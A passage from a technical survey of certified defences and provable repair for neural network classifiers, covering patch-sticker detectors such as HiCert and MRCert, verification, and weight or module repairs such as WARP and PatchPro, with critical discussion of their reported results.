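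If a mask hides the sticker and its copy has the right label, the earlier proof still applies, even when other copies are wrong. The attacker therefore has to place the sticker under masks whose copies have the wrong label, and HiCert, the group's detector, only needs a further check for those places. The network often labels these copies with low confidence, meaning that it assigns a low probability to its answer. The copy whose mask hides the sticker looks the same before and after the attack, so the attack cannot change its low confidence.

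HiCert uses this with a confidence threshold τ. It warns if any copy has a different label from the picture or a confidence below τ. It certifies a clean picture if every wrongly labelled copy has a confidence below τ. The attacker must then leave either a disagreement or a copy with confidence below τ, so HiCert warns.

The certified accuracy looks impressive. On ImageNet with 32-pixel stickers, it rises from 69.3% with simple masking to 82.0% at τ = 0.8, just below the clean accuracy of 82.5%. The same change raises it from 75.0% to 88.4% on CIFAR-100 with 35-pixel stickers (clean accuracy 90.2%), and from 74.3% to 91.7% on a German traffic sign dataset with 32-pixel stickers (clean accuracy 97.5%).

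However, this measure also counts clean pictures that trigger a warning. At τ = 1 HiCert would warn about and certify every picture, so its certified accuracy would equal its clean accuracy. The last column of the next table counts only pictures that are correctly classified, certified and free of a warning when clean, as robust accuracy with detection requires. The figures are for ImageNet with 32-pixel stickers.

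| Confidence threshold τ | Certified accuracy | Warnings among correctly classified clean pictures | Correct, certified and no warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (simple masking) | 69.3% | 16.0% | 69.3% |
| 0.5 | 77.9% | 25.6% | 61.4% |
| 0.7 | 81.2% | 37.6% | 51.5% |
| 0.8 | 82.0% | 48.6% | 42.4% |
| 0.9 | 82.4% | 83.4% | 13.7% |

By the stricter measure, HiCert does worse than simple masking at every threshold in the table, but its answers are more reliable when it gives no warning. At τ = 0.8, 97.5% of the clean pictures that trigger no warning get the right label, compared with 91.3% for simple masking. That gain could justify many false alarms at a checkpoint where staff can handle them, but not in a service that has to answer most requests automatically.

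Zhou and colleagues also use a stricter definition of detection than PatchCensor and CrossCert do. Suppose a network misclassifies a cliff warning as a sign that lifts the speed limit, and the detector gives a warning on the clean picture. An attacker could add a sticker that stops the warning without changing the wrong label. PatchCensor's definition doesn't count this as an attack, because the label hasn't changed. HiCert has to warn whenever the label is wrong, whether or not the sticker made it wrong. Of the 8,751 ImageNet pictures that the network misclassified, simple masking could certify only one picture under this definition. HiCert at τ = 0.8 certified about two thirds.

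A missing certificate is much stronger evidence that an attack exists when the defense is masking than when the defense is against small changes to the whole picture. Zhou and colleagues attacked 500 pictures from each dataset, starting from 80 random points and taking 150 steps from each. Although the search targeted only the classifier, its 32-pixel stickers got past simple masking without a warning on almost all the ImageNet and CIFAR-100 pictures that lacked a certificate, and on more than a quarter of the traffic signs that lacked one.

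Some pictures cannot be certified even at τ = 0.9, because a mask can change what they show. When a mask covers the dial of a combination lock, the network predicts "padlock" with 95% confidence. In a picture of a flagpole beside a church, the network predicts "church" with 96% confidence when a mask hides the flag.

HiCert is fast because it needs only one round of masks. It takes 155 milliseconds per picture with 36 masks and 20 milliseconds with four masks, while the unprotected network takes 4 milliseconds. Defending against stickers of other shapes mainly causes more false alarms. With a total sticker area of 1%, HiCert gave warnings on 47.1% of correctly classified clean pictures when defending against one square, 55.6% when the sticker could be any rectangle, and 61.2% for two squares.

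### MRCert: certifying a picture that already carries a sticker

PatchCleanser certifies clean pictures that the defender has tested beforehand, but in use, a picture may arrive with a sticker already on it. If the stickered picture can also get a recovery certificate, its label must match the clean original's, because pasting the original pixels back over the sticker is an allowed sticker attack. This is the sticker version of the full-radius rule, which accepts an input only if the verifier can certify the whole budget around it.

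*MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proves that existing masking methods cannot issue this certificate where it matters most. Suppose PatchCleanser has certified the clean stop sign, and a sticker makes the underlying network answer "speed limit" for the whole picture. The network still answers "stop" on the copy whose mask hides the sticker, so the masked copies cannot all match its answer for the whole picture, and the certificate fails. PatchCleanser still returns "stop", but the operator has no proof for that picture.

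MRCert, presented by the group in October 2026, uses up to four masks at once. It first checks whether the picture's label stays the same under any two masks, and if so, returns that label. Otherwise, it looks for a mask that gives a copy whose label stays the same under any two more masks, which suggests that the first mask has hidden a single sticker. It then returns that copy's label. A further step handles pictures with two stickers, because a certificate for a picture that already has one sticker must also cover versions with another sticker somewhere else.

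Certifying a label takes one more mask than returning it. If MRCert returned the picture's own label, that label must stay the same under any three masks; if it returned the label of a masked copy, that label must stay the same under any three further masks. So if a clean picture keeps its label under any four masks, MRCert is guaranteed to return and certify that label for the picture and for every version of it with one sticker.

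On ImageNet with 16-pixel stickers, which cover 0.5% of the picture, MRCert had a clean accuracy of 81.3%. It certified 57.8% of the pictures for ordinary recovery and 38.7% for the double guarantee. PatchCURE, a 2024 successor to PatchCleanser, certified 63.5% for ordinary recovery but cannot provide the double guarantee. The voting method from CrossCert certified 30.5% for the double guarantee, but its clean accuracy was only 71.4%. With 32-pixel stickers, MRCert certified 39.5% for ordinary recovery and 15.6% for the double guarantee. On CIFAR-10, MRCert had a clean accuracy of about 98%. It certified 86.2% for ordinary recovery and 63.3% for the double guarantee with 16-pixel stickers, and 67.4% and 28.2% with 32-pixel stickers.

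Zhou and colleagues also attacked 500 ImageNet pictures with 16-pixel stickers, which reduced the unprotected network's accuracy to 14.6%. MRCert returned the right label with a certificate for 35.1% of the pictures that fooled the network, while PatchCURE did so for none. MRCert's additional certificates came with some loss of accuracy. Over all 500 pictures, it gave the right label in 62.4% of cases, compared with 67.6% for PatchCURE. With 32-pixel stickers, the figures were 49.0% and 62.2%.

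Like the full-radius rule, the certificate cannot correct a wrong label on the clean image, and it holds only if the attacker has added at most one sticker of the declared size.

### What recovery costs and what detection costs

The next table compares the methods on ImageNet with stickers covering 2% of the picture. The accuracies for PatchCensor and PatchCleanser come from the CrossCert experiments. The times were measured on different hardware, so only large differences mean much. The times for PatchCleanser, CrossCert and MRCert are for certifying the test set.

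| Method | What it guarantees | Certified accuracy | Clean accuracy | Seconds per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCensor | A warning if the label changes | 66.21% | 81.83% | 0.92 |
| CrossCert | A warning if the label changes | 63.15% | 81.79% | 3.0 |
| HiCert, τ = 0.5 | A warning if the label is wrong | 77.9% | 82.5% | 0.16 |
| PatchCleanser | The right label | 57.83% | 81.79% | 2.7–2.9 |
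| MRCert | The right label | 39.5% | 81.3% | 2.4 |
| CrossCert | The right label and no warning | 39.52% | 81.79% | 3.0 |
| MRCert | The right label and a certificate, even with a sticker | 15.6% | 81.3% | 2.4 |

PatchCensor and PatchCleanser give the most direct comparison because they used the same type of network. Proving the right label, rather than just a warning, lowers certified accuracy by about 8 points and takes several times as much computation. The accuracy gap depends on how well the network classifies images with missing areas. On CIFAR-10, with stickers covering 2.4% of the image, the gap is only 1.5 points (90.22% for PatchCensor and 88.71% for PatchCleanser).

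Detection has drawbacks that certified accuracy does not measure. Simple masking warned about 16% of the clean pictures that the network in the HiCert experiments classified correctly, while PatchCleanser labels every picture without warnings. The difference is greater during an attack. If an attacker puts a sticker on each of 10,000 pictures, PatchCleanser will still label at least 5,783 correctly, but it may mislabel the other 4,217 without warning. PatchCensor limits the unnoticed errors to 3,379, but it may give no usable answers, because the attacker can turn every certified picture into a warning. Detection is the better choice if someone can take over when the system warns, and recovery is better if the system has to keep working on its own.

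### Verifying a network without masks

Masking protects a system by changing how it answers, whereas a verifier would have to prove that an unmodified network withstands stickers. The obvious way is to solve a separate problem for each position, but with several stickers the number of combinations of positions grows quickly. Nakagawa and colleagues presented a method in November 2026 that handles all positions at once.

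The picture is divided into non-overlapping blocks, and the attacker may change at most k of them, each by an ℓ2 distance of up to ε. The verifier replaces this rule with a looser one that lets the attacker change any number of blocks, as long as the ℓ2 sizes of the changes add up to at most kε. Every attack that the original rule allows also satisfies the looser one, so a proof for the looser rule covers them all. The looser rule also removes the choice of blocks, which had made the problem slow.

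The ReLUs need a similar step. The verifier describes each ReLU by equations and inequalities that involve products of the network's values. It then treats each product as a separate unknown, and replaces the requirement that these unknowns equal the actual products with a weaker condition on the whole matrix of products. This is a semidefinite relaxation, which standard software can solve. On digits shrunk to 5 × 5 pixels, the bound was on average only 0.34% looser than when the solver also had to choose the block, and a typical problem took 0.06 seconds instead of 23 seconds.

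On full-size MNIST digits, the method verified 91 of 100 test pictures for an adversarially trained network with two layers of 20 neurons. The best earlier verifier proved 70, but the earlier methods prove a harder property because they allow changes across the whole picture. With three layers of 100 neurons, the new method verified 69% of pictures after either adversarial or ordinary training, while the best earlier verifier proved 4% after adversarial training and 84% after ordinary training.

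These proofs are still far from applying to a sticker on a road sign. Each block had four pixels. The 91% result is for ε = 0.1, but turning four black pixels white is an ℓ2 change of 2. Each proof also rules out only one wrong digit. Because the blocks are fixed, a sticker the size of one block can overlap four of them, and the verifier would then have to allow for changes in all four.

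## Repairing a network's weights with a proof

Detectors and masks leave the network unchanged, so a picture that fools the classifier once will fool it again. The operator depends on the detector to catch it each time. Once the operator has used logged alarms or a verifier's counterexamples to find where the network fails, they may prefer to correct it.

Retraining with the failures added to the training data can take days or weeks, and the original data may be private or lost. Fine-tuning is faster because it continues training from the current weights with a small set of examples, but it often damages the network's performance on other inputs. Neither method guarantees that the failures disappear. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) presents a method that calculates new weights for one layer by solving a set of inequalities. The method either corrects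 every input in the repair set or proves that no change to that layer could.

### Why changing one weight has two effects

Sotoudeh and Thakur explain the difficulty with a network that has a single input, x. For inputs between 0 and 2 it computes

u = ReLU(x),  v = ReLU(x − 1),  output = v − u.

Below x = 1, v is zero and the output is −x. Above x = 1, both units are on and the output is (x − 1) − x = −1. The graph has two straight pieces, one falling and one flat, which meet at x = 1.

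Changing the weight on x in the second unit from 1 to 2 gives v = ReLU(2x − 1). The flat piece becomes (2x − 1) − x = x − 1, which rises. But v now becomes positive above x = 0.5 instead of x = 1, which moves the border between the pieces. The input 0.75 therefore moves from the falling piece to the rising piece, and its output changes from −0.75 to −0.25.

In a large network, changing an early layer can move many borders, and the output for a given input follows a new formula each time a border passes it. Finding suitable weights is NP-hard even for a single layer. Goldberger, Adi and colleagues (2020) used a verifier to search for such weights in *Minimal Modifications of Deep Neural Networks using Verification*. For a fixed input, they built a second network whose inputs were the unknown changes to one layer's weights. They then used the verifier to check whether any changes of size δ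 or less would produce the right answer, and varied δ to find the smallest repair. Each extra input in the repair set adds another copy of the network to the verification problem. According to Sotoudeh and Thakur, this method could repair only three points of an aircraft network after running for a few days.

Sotoudeh and Thakur avoid the difficulty by running two copies of the network. The first copy keeps the original weights and determines only which units are on. The second copy computes the output, but each of its units is on exactly when its counterpart in the first copy is on. Before the repair, both copies have the same weights, so the pair gives the same outputs as the original network. The repair changes only the second copy, so the borders stay where they are.

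The pieces may then no longer meet. If the weight in v changes from 1 to 2 only in the second copy, the output falls toward −1 as x approaches 1 from below, but continues from 0 just above x = 1. A function with this jump has no Lipschitz constant, so the certificates that take little compute because they rely on that constant do not apply to it.

### Repairing two points

Suppose the network's outputs at x = 0.5 and x = 1.5, which are −0.5 and −1, must move into the ranges [−1, −0.8] and [−0.2, 0]. Let c be the change to the weight on x in u, d the change to the weight on x in v, and e the change to the constant in v. Because the units' on-off states are fixed, each change contributes to the output in proportion to its size:

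output at 0.5 = −0.5 − 0.5c
output at 1.5 = −1 − 1.5c + 1.5d + e.

The first requirement holds if c is between 0.6 and 1, and the second if −1.5c + 1.5d + e is between 0.8 and 1. Finding the smallest total change that satisfies linear inequalities like these is a linear program, which standard software can solve in polynomial time. With c at its minimum of 0.6, 1.5d + e has to be at least 1.7. Raising d achieves this with a smaller change than raising e, because each unit of d counts one and a half times. The solution is c = 0.6, d ≈ 1.13 and e = 0, and the new outputs are −0.8 and −0.2.

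For a classifier, the requirement that the right class outscore every other class is also a set of linear inequalities. The method works for all common activation functions, not only ReLU. Sotoudeh and Thakur prove that the repair is the smallest possible change to the chosen layer of the second copy, measured by either the sum or the largest of the weight changes. If the linear program has no solution, no change to that layer of the second copy can correct the whole repair set.

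Both new outputs in the example are at the edge of their permitted ranges, because the solver changes the weights as little as possible. The repair may therefore not hold for nearby inputs. At x = 0.49 the repaired network's output is −0.784, which is outside the range required at x = 0.5. If that range were the condition for a correct answer, an attacker could evade the repair with a tiny change to the input. The defender can add a safety margin by narrowing the ranges, but a proof about single points still doesn't cover the inputs around them.

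### Repairing a whole region

Suppose instead that every input from 0.5 to 1.5 must have an output between −0.8 and −0.4. On a straight piece, the highest and lowest outputs are always at the ends, so checking the ends is enough. This region covers parts of two pieces, from 0.5 to 1 and from 1 to 1.5. The point x = 1 needs two checks, one for each piece, because the two pieces may give different outputs there.

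On the left piece, the requirement at 0.5 allows c between −0.2 and 0.6, and the requirement at 1 allows c between −0.6 and −0.2, so c must be −0.2. With that change the right piece meets its requirements too, so d and e can stay at zero. The output is now −0.8x on the left, which runs from −0.4 to −0.8, and 0.2x − 1 on the right, which runs from −0.8 to −0.7. Meeting the requirements at the four endpoints is enough to correct all of the infinitely many inputs on the two pieces.

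With more inputs, the pieces become polygons or their higher-dimensional equivalents, and the repair has to hold at all their corners. The corners must be found before the solver computes the weights, which is possible because the borders don't move. The activation function must also consist of straight pieces, as ReLU does.

The number of corners limits what the method can repair. In a network with m units, the expected number of pieces in a region of n dimensions grows roughly as mⁿ. Sotoudeh and Thakur could compute the pieces efficiently only along lines and on two-dimensional slices. An ℓ∞ budget around a CIFAR-10 image is a box in 3,072 dimensions. Even if the whole box were a single straight piece, it would have 2³⁰⁷² corners. The method therefore can't repair the regions that certificates for image classifiers usually cover.

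### How well the repairs worked

A proof about the repair set doesn't cover other inputs, so researchers also measure drawdown, the accuracy lost on inputs unlike those in the repair set, and generalization, the accuracy gained on new inputs similar to those in the set.

The first of three experiments used SqueezeNet, an image classifier with 727,626 weights, reduced to nine ImageNet classes. The network classified 93.6% of ordinary photographs correctly but only 18.6% of 752 difficult ones. The difficult photographs came from Natural Adversarial Examples, a collection of unaltered pictures that modern networks often get wrong, such as one of a fox squirrel that SqueezeNet classified as a sea lion with 99% confidence.

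The repair corrected all 752 photographs. Sotoudeh and Thakur tried repairing each of ten layers in turn and measured drawdown on about 500 ordinary photographs. The table gives drawdown in percentage points and includes two fine-tuning settings for comparison. They also report the results for the worst layers.

| Photographs in the repair set | Best layer | Worst layer | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
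| 100 | 3.6 | 39.0 | 8.2 and 10.2 |
| 200 | 1.1 | 40.8 | 9.6 and 9.6 |
| 400 | 5.1 | 51.4 | 11.1 and 13.8 |
| 752 | 5.3 | 58.8 | 13.4 and 15.4 |

Fine-tuning also corrected every photograph in the repair set, but it took 82 to 153 minutes when the set contained all 752, compared with eight and a half minutes for repairing the best layer. A more cautious form of fine-tuning, which stopped as soon as accuracy on held-back photographs began to drop, caused no drawdown but left more than 80% of the difficult photographs misclassified.

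The results depend heavily on which layer is repaired. With 752 photographs, seven of the ten layers had a repair, two provably had none, and the solver ran out of time on the remaining one. Repairing later layers generally gave lower drawdown. The worst repair had a drawdown of 58.8 points even though it was the smallest possible repair to its layer, because a small change in the weights can have a large effect on the outputs. The figure of 5.3 may slightly understate the drawdown, since the researchers picked the best layer using the same 500 photographs on which they report it. They did not measure generalization because the difficult photographs have no common feature that a repair could carry over to new ones.

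The second experiment did measure it, on handwritten digits. A network with 88,010 weights classified 96.5% of clean MNIST digits correctly but only 19.5% of digits with simulated fog. For each of 100 digits, Sotoudeh and Thakur drew a line from the clean picture to its foggy version, with fog increasing along the line. They then repaired the network for every point on these lines. This required checks at 16,024 corner points but took only 18 seconds when they repaired the last layer. The repaired network provably classified every point on all 100 lines correctly, and its accuracy on 10,000 unseen foggy digits rose to 65.5%, with a drawdown of 5.9 points. Repairing the second-to-last layer instead took eleven minutes and gave 62.4% accuracy on unseen foggy digits, with a drawdown of 2.4 points.

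Fine-tuning could do better than provable repair by these measurements. With its better setting, accuracy on the unseen foggy digits rose to 79.5%, with a drawdown of only 3.2 points. But the other setting led to a drawdown of 31.4 points, and with 50 lines it left the network's accuracy close to random guessing after half an hour. Fine-tuning also uses only points sampled from the lines, so it gives no guarantee about the points in between. Provable repair's advantages here are the proof and not having to search for good settings, rather than higher average accuracy.

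The third experiment used a network for avoiding collisions between aircraft, which takes five numbers describing the situation and chooses one of five instructions. A verifier had shown that the network breaks one of its safety rules, which permits only two of the instructions in a certain five-dimensional region. Sotoudeh and Thakur couldn't compute the pieces of the whole region, so they repaired ten random two-dimensional slices of it. A linear program can't express "either of these two instructions", so at each corner point they required the network to choose whichever of the two already had the higher score.

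The repair took 21 seconds and succeeded only in the last layer. The repaired network made no errors on 5,466 points that the original had got right. It also corrected 5,176 of 5,466 other violations of the rule, or 94.7%. Fine-tuning corrected slightly more of them (95.8%) but introduced errors at 650 points that had been right. Among the points sampled from the repair set, it raised the number of errors from 3 to 181.

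The repaired aircraft network still breaks the safety rule, as the 290 remaining violations show. The proof covers ten flat slices of a five-dimensional region. These slices have no volume in five dimensions, so a situation picked at random from the region would almost certainly fall outside them. The repair set must include every input for which the operator needs a guarantee, which was not possible here.

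Drawdown and generalization are averages over samples, so they are a poor guide to what an attacker can achieve. They also depend on which inputs the researchers sample. Drawdown can hide new errors because it subtracts gains from losses. If a repair breaks the answers for 50 of 1,000 test pictures and corrects 40 others, drawdown is only one percentage point, but an attacker has 50 new pictures to use. None of the three experiments included an attack on the repaired network. A repair of this kind also doesn't guarantee that earlier certificates still hold, so a verifier has to check the new network again.

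### Keeping the original architecture

The paired network needs some extra computation, and software written for ordinary networks may not accept it. Tao, Nawas and colleagues (2023), in *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, found a way to repair regions by changing only the weights of the ordinary network. The two main earlier methods, Sotoudeh and Thakur's and the one in *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (2021), change the architecture.

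Repairing an ordinary network at the corners of a region does not guarantee correct outputs inside it. In an example from Tao and colleagues, every input from 1.5 to 3 must have an output between 0 and 0.4. Adjusting the weights until both ends comply gives outputs of 0.35 and 0.4 there. But two straight pieces of the network's graph meet at x = 2, where the output is 0.532, above the limit.

Their method first moves the border out of the region's interior. In the example, it changes the first layer so that the pieces meet at x = 3, one end of the region. The whole region then lies on one piece, so repairing the two ends also repairs everything between them. The final outputs run in a straight line from 0.1 to 0.4.

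To do this with a linear program, the method records which units are on at one reference point for the region and adds inequalities that keep each unit in the same state at every corner. A unit in the same state at every corner is also in that state everywhere between them, so the whole region stays on one piece. The method can change the weights of one layer and the constants of all later layers in a single step, then repeat this elsewhere in the network. It runs in polynomial time, and Tao and colleagues report that it is faster and generalizes better than both predecessors. They applied it to large ImageNet classifiers, including one with 152 layers.

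The extra inequalities are stricter than the task requires, so this method would miss a good repair in which the region spans several pieces. Its failure therefore doesn't prove that a repair is impossible, and a repair it finds may not be the smallest. The running time also depends on the number of corners, so the method still can't feasibly handle a full ℓ∞ budget around a picture.

*Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) uses interval bounds to cover a whole set of inputs around each sample without needing a list of the set's corners. The repair is meant to stop networks from discriminating against individuals, but interval bounds are also the usual tool for proving how a network behaves on every input within an attacker's budget.

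### WARP: repairing text classifiers

Earlier provable repairs of transformers changed only the final layer, which is small. In a classifier with two classes, it may have 1,536 weights, too few to correct the classification of many texts without disturbing that of others. *WARP* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, April 2026) presents a method that changes the layer before it, which has 589,824 weights in the two networks tested, BERT and its smaller relative DistilBERT. Both are older transformers that classify text rather than generate it. Their tasks were to decide whether a text is positive or negative (SST-2) and whether one sentence follows from another (RTE).

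WARP uses a repair set of 47 to 108 attacked texts that the network gets wrong, and a second set of 200 or 800 texts whose answers must stay the same. After brief fine-tuning that makes the chosen layer easier to repair, WARP approximates the effect of a weight change on each text's scores with a straight line. It then looks for the smallest change that gives the right class a lead of at least 1.0 on the attacked texts and keeps a lead of at least 0.3 on the others. Because the approximation is inexact, WARP updates the weights, recomputes the approximation and repeats the search. In the four main experiments this took four to six rounds and at most 77 seconds.

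Hsu and colleagues give three guarantees. One is that if WARP finishes before its round limit, the network gives the right answer for every text in the repair set, with a lead of at least 1.0. This follows from the stopping rule, because WARP checks the leads in the actual network rather than in the approximation.

The guarantee for the second set is weaker because it depends on the straight-line approximation. For SST-2, the lead was slightly below 0.3 after the repair for 2 of 800 texts in DistilBERT and 14 of 800 in BERT. Both models still classified these texts correctly.

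The third guarantee is a certified radius around each repaired text. WARP calculates it from the correct class's lead and a Lipschitz constant for the last two layers. This is the method used for image classifiers, except that WARP divides by 2 instead of √2, which is a little more cautious. The radii ranged from 0.014 to 0.753.

However, these distances apply to the 768 numbers that enter the repaired layer, not to the text. An attacker changes letters or words, and the earlier layers turn the new text into new numbers. No one has proved how far a given rewording can move them, so the radius doesn't guarantee that the network withstands any particular kind of rewording. The boxes used to verify the chatbot filter in safeNLP have a similar limitation. With DistilBERT on SST-2, for half of 1,207 other attacked texts, the distance to the nearest repaired text was at least 36.9 times the repaired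 text's certified radius.

Hsu and colleagues argue that the repaired texts stay robust far beyond the radii. They tried 1,000 random changes at each of a series of growing distances, and the answer typically first changed at 25 times the radius for DistilBERT and 250 to 400 times for BERT. But this test overstates how far an attacker would have to go, because random changes are weak attacks in a space of 768 dimensions. If the border between the classes were flat, the best of 1,000 random directions would typically reach it only at eight or nine times the shortest distance.

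The results on unseen attacks were measured, not proved. The texts come from AdvGLUE, an existing collection of attacked texts, and were made with the same six attack methods as the repair set. In the table, "fine-tuning" means the better of two versions, one that changed all layers and one that changed a small part of one layer.

| Task and network | Unseen attacks, original | Unseen attacks, fine-tuning | Unseen attacks, WARP | Ordinary texts, original | Ordinary texts, WARP |
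|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, DistilBERT | 22.3% | 56.7% | 69.0% | 98.2% | 91.4% |
| SST-2, BERT | 23.2% | 60.0% | 64.7% | 98.5% | 92.7% |
| RTE, DistilBERT | 37.4% | 36.3% | 44.1% | 99.2% | 83.8% |
| RTE, BERT | 39.3% | 40.6% | 47.9% | 99.0% | 86.2% |

On SST-2, repairing the network on about a hundred texts raised accuracy on unseen attacks by more than 40 points. The RTE results are much less useful, because both repaired networks scored below the 50% expected from guessing between the task's two possible answers. Repair also lowered accuracy on ordinary texts by about 6 to 7 points on SST-2 and 13 to 15 on RTE. The attacks were fixed in advance, and Hsu and colleagues did not test an adaptive attack on the repaired network.

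The number of texts whose answers WARP has to preserve strongly affects the results, as these figures for DistilBERT on SST-2 show.

| Texts to preserve | Accuracy on unseen attacks | Accuracy on ordinary texts | Median certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.5% | 0.8% | 1.057 |
| 50 | 76.9% | 52.9% | 0.305 |
| 200 | 72.0% | 79.8% | 0.255 |
| 800 | 69.0% | 91.4% | 0.211 |
| 2,400 | 64.3% | 95.8% | 0.138 |

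When WARP is given no texts to preserve, the repaired network has the best accuracy on attacks and the largest radii but misclassifies almost every ordinary text. The repair set contains only texts that the original network misclassified. With two classes, WARP can correct them all by reversing every answer the network gives, and it seems to have done nearly that. Its proofs about the repair set would still be valid, even though the repaired network is useless.

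## Patch modules added beside a network

Changing a weight can affect inputs far from the repair set, so some methods keep the original weights and build a small extra network for each failure. The repaired system adds the extra network's output to the original output only for inputs close to that failure.

*Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* introduced a method of this kind, REASSURE, in 2021. One example in the paper is a network with inputs x and y between 0 and 1, whose output should stay between 0 and 2:

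output = ReLU(x + 2y − 1) + ReLU(2x − y).

At x = y = 0.9 the output is 2.6. Wherever both ReLUs are on, the output is 3x + y − 1, which reaches 3 at x = y = 1. Subtracting a third of this expression brings the whole piece back into range. REASSURE applies this kind of correction through a component that equals 1 on the faulty piece and falls to 0 just outside it, so inputs farther away keep their old outputs.

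The region an attacker can reach around one image crosses a huge number of pieces, but REASSURE corrects only those that contain a known failure. PatchPro, introduced in *Patch Synthesis for Property Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Chi, Ma and colleagues, 2024), repairs that whole region instead. It combines all three defences: an indicator detects inputs near a known failure, a module corrects the output there, and a verifier proves that the correction works.

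### Training a module until the proof succeeds

PatchPro starts from clean pictures that an attack program has managed to alter so that the network N gets them wrong. Each clean picture xᵢ has a region Bᵢ, which contains every input within an ℓ∞ distance r of it, and a module Pᵢ. For an input x inside at least one region, the repaired network computes

F(x) = N(x) + the sum of Pᵢ(x) over all i for which x is in Bᵢ.

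The indicator decides which modules to switch on by comparing x with the stored pictures.

To train a module, PatchPro runs a verifier called DeepPoly on the network and module together. For each wrong class, DeepPoly calculates an upper bound on how much that class could outscore the right one anywhere in the region. The training loss is the sum of the positive bounds, and training changes only the module's weights. Once the loss reaches zero, no wrong class can outscore the right one anywhere in the region.

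For the toy network with the score 2a − b, the right answer at a = 0.6 and b = 0.5 is "yes", but an attacker with a budget of 0.25 can lower the score to −0.05, which gives a loss of 0.05. A module that adds 0.1 to the score throughout the square of inputs within that budget raises the lowest score to 0.05. The loss is then zero, and the answer is provably "yes" everywhere in the square.

The loss may stay above zero because DeepPoly's bounds are loose. PatchPro then cuts the region in two along the input value that contributes most to the loss and bounds each half separately. It allows 25 rounds of training and cutting. If some region still has no proof after that, it returns the repaired network without a guarantee. Where regions overlap, the indicator switches on several modules at once, and a proof for one module alone does not cover their sum.

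### Results on handwritten digits

Chi and colleagues repaired three MNIST networks, using 50 to 1,000 attacked digits and budgets of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.3 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). They compared PatchPro with several earlier methods, including the linear-program repair of Sotoudeh and Thakur and the architecture-preserving repair of Tao and colleagues. For those two, they tried every eligible layer and reported the best result. The table shows the hardest setting for the convolutional network, with 1,000 attacked digits and a budget of 0.3.

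| Repair method | Known attacks corrected | Drawdown in points | Ten further attacks per digit, share corrected | Known digits that withstand AutoAttack | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sotoudeh and Thakur | 100% | 56.5 | 85.9% | 0% | 424 |
| Tao and colleagues | 100% | 2.2 | 70.6% | 0% | 1,667 |
| PatchPro | 100% | 0.0 | 100% | 100% | 1,283 |

All three methods corrected the 1,000 attacked digits, as their proofs guarantee. The two weight repairs also corrected most of the further attacks, but when AutoAttack targeted the repaired network, it succeeded on every known digit. This doesn't contradict the repairs' proofs, which covered only single points in this test because the whole region around a digit has too many corners to check.

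The difference in drawdown between the methods depends on the budget. At a budget of 0.05, with the same network and number of digits, drawdown was 1.8 points for Sotoudeh and Thakur's method and zero for the other two.

REASSURE had no drawdown either, but it was slow and protected little. With 200 attacked digits at a budget of 0.3, it took 1,794 seconds, compared with 88 for PatchPro, and corrected only 3.6% of the further attacks. With 500 digits it ran out of time or memory.

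PatchPro's modules for digits are single linear layers with 7,850 weights each, so repairing 1,000 digits adds 7.85 million weights.

PatchPro's guarantee for these regions is genuine, but a much simpler rule would also provide it by returning a stored picture's label for any input within r of that picture. The indicator already makes this comparison, so the rule needs no module, training or verifier. The modules are therefore worth having only if they also help with other inputs, or if the requirement is more complicated than a single label.

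### A safety rule for aircraft

The aircraft collision networks have a requirement of the second kind. Chi and colleagues took 35 of these networks that break one of their safety rules and trained a separate module for each, as large as the original network. The rule applies to a fixed region of the five input numbers, so the received input alone determines whether the indicator switches the module on.

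All 35 repairs had a proof for the whole region, not just for flat slices of it. PatchPro corrected all of 5,000 further violations per network and changed none of the answers in a separate test set. It took 21 seconds on average. ART, an older method that trains the original network's weights against a verifier's bound, also corrected every violation and took 17 seconds, but it changed 5.2% of the answers in that test set.

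Sotoudeh and Thakur's method changed 88.8% of the other answers and REASSURE changed 85.1%. These results are surprisingly poor, since Sotoudeh and Thakur's repair kept every correct answer they checked in their own aircraft experiment, which used a different rule, and REASSURE's correction is meant to fade out just beyond the faulty piece. The poor results may be due as much to how Chi and colleagues set up the older methods as to the methods themselves.

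### Pictures outside the repaired regions

Most pictures that a service receives are not close to any stored one. For such a picture, PatchPro switches on all the modules it trained for the label that the original network gives. The hope is that modules trained to defend the label "cat" around some pictures of cats will also defend it around others.

Suppose the toy network has a second known input, a = 0, b = 0.7, where the right answer is "no". An attacker with a budget of 0.25 can raise its score to 0.05, so its module subtracts 0.1. A new clean input, a = 0.3, b = 0.55, lies outside both squares and scores 0.05, which gives the correct answer "yes". An attacker shifts each value by 0.02, to a = 0.28, b = 0.57, which lowers the score to −0.01.

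If the system chose the module before the attack, using the clean input's label, it adds 0.1 and the score is 0.09, so the answer is still "yes". If the system has only the attacked input, the original network labels it "no", so the system subtracts 0.1 and the score falls to −0.11, which strengthens the wrong answer.

Chi and colleagues' defence uses the first rule, which gives every altered version of a picture the same modules that the system assigned to the clean one. With this defence, 98.2% of the MNIST test digits withstood AutoAttack at a budget of 0.3, while the other methods that finished scored zero. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the figures were 93.4% for one network and 88.3% for another. On Tiny ImageNet at 4/255, they were 64.4% and 68.2%.

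Those last four figures are exactly the networks' accuracies on clean pictures, so by this measure the attacks had no effect. The best CIFAR-10 network in Bunzel's list reaches only about 75% at 8/255. Accuracy probably stayed this high because the choice of modules gives the system the clean picture's label. A module that always has to favour one class can add a large number to that class's score, whatever the picture shows.

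Another experiment by Chi and colleagues supports this explanation. They replaced the separate modules with one shared by all classes, so that switching it on no longer revealed the label. On the first CIFAR-10 network at 8/255, with 1,000 attacked pictures, the share of test pictures that withstood AutoAttack fell from 93.4% to 1.9%. A single linear layer also has less capacity than 1,000 of them, which may account for some of the drop.

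A real service usually receives only the altered picture, and an operator who already had the clean one could use its label instead. If the modules do reinforce whichever label selects them, the repaired network will give the same answer as the original network outside the stored regions, and will be just as easy to fool. Adversarial training avoids this problem because it produces an ordinary network that needs no information about the clean picture. In the same MNIST experiments, an adversarially trained network resisted AutoAttack on 92.1% of test digits at the small budget of 0.05, but adversarial training failed completely at 0.3.

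### Turning to a detector

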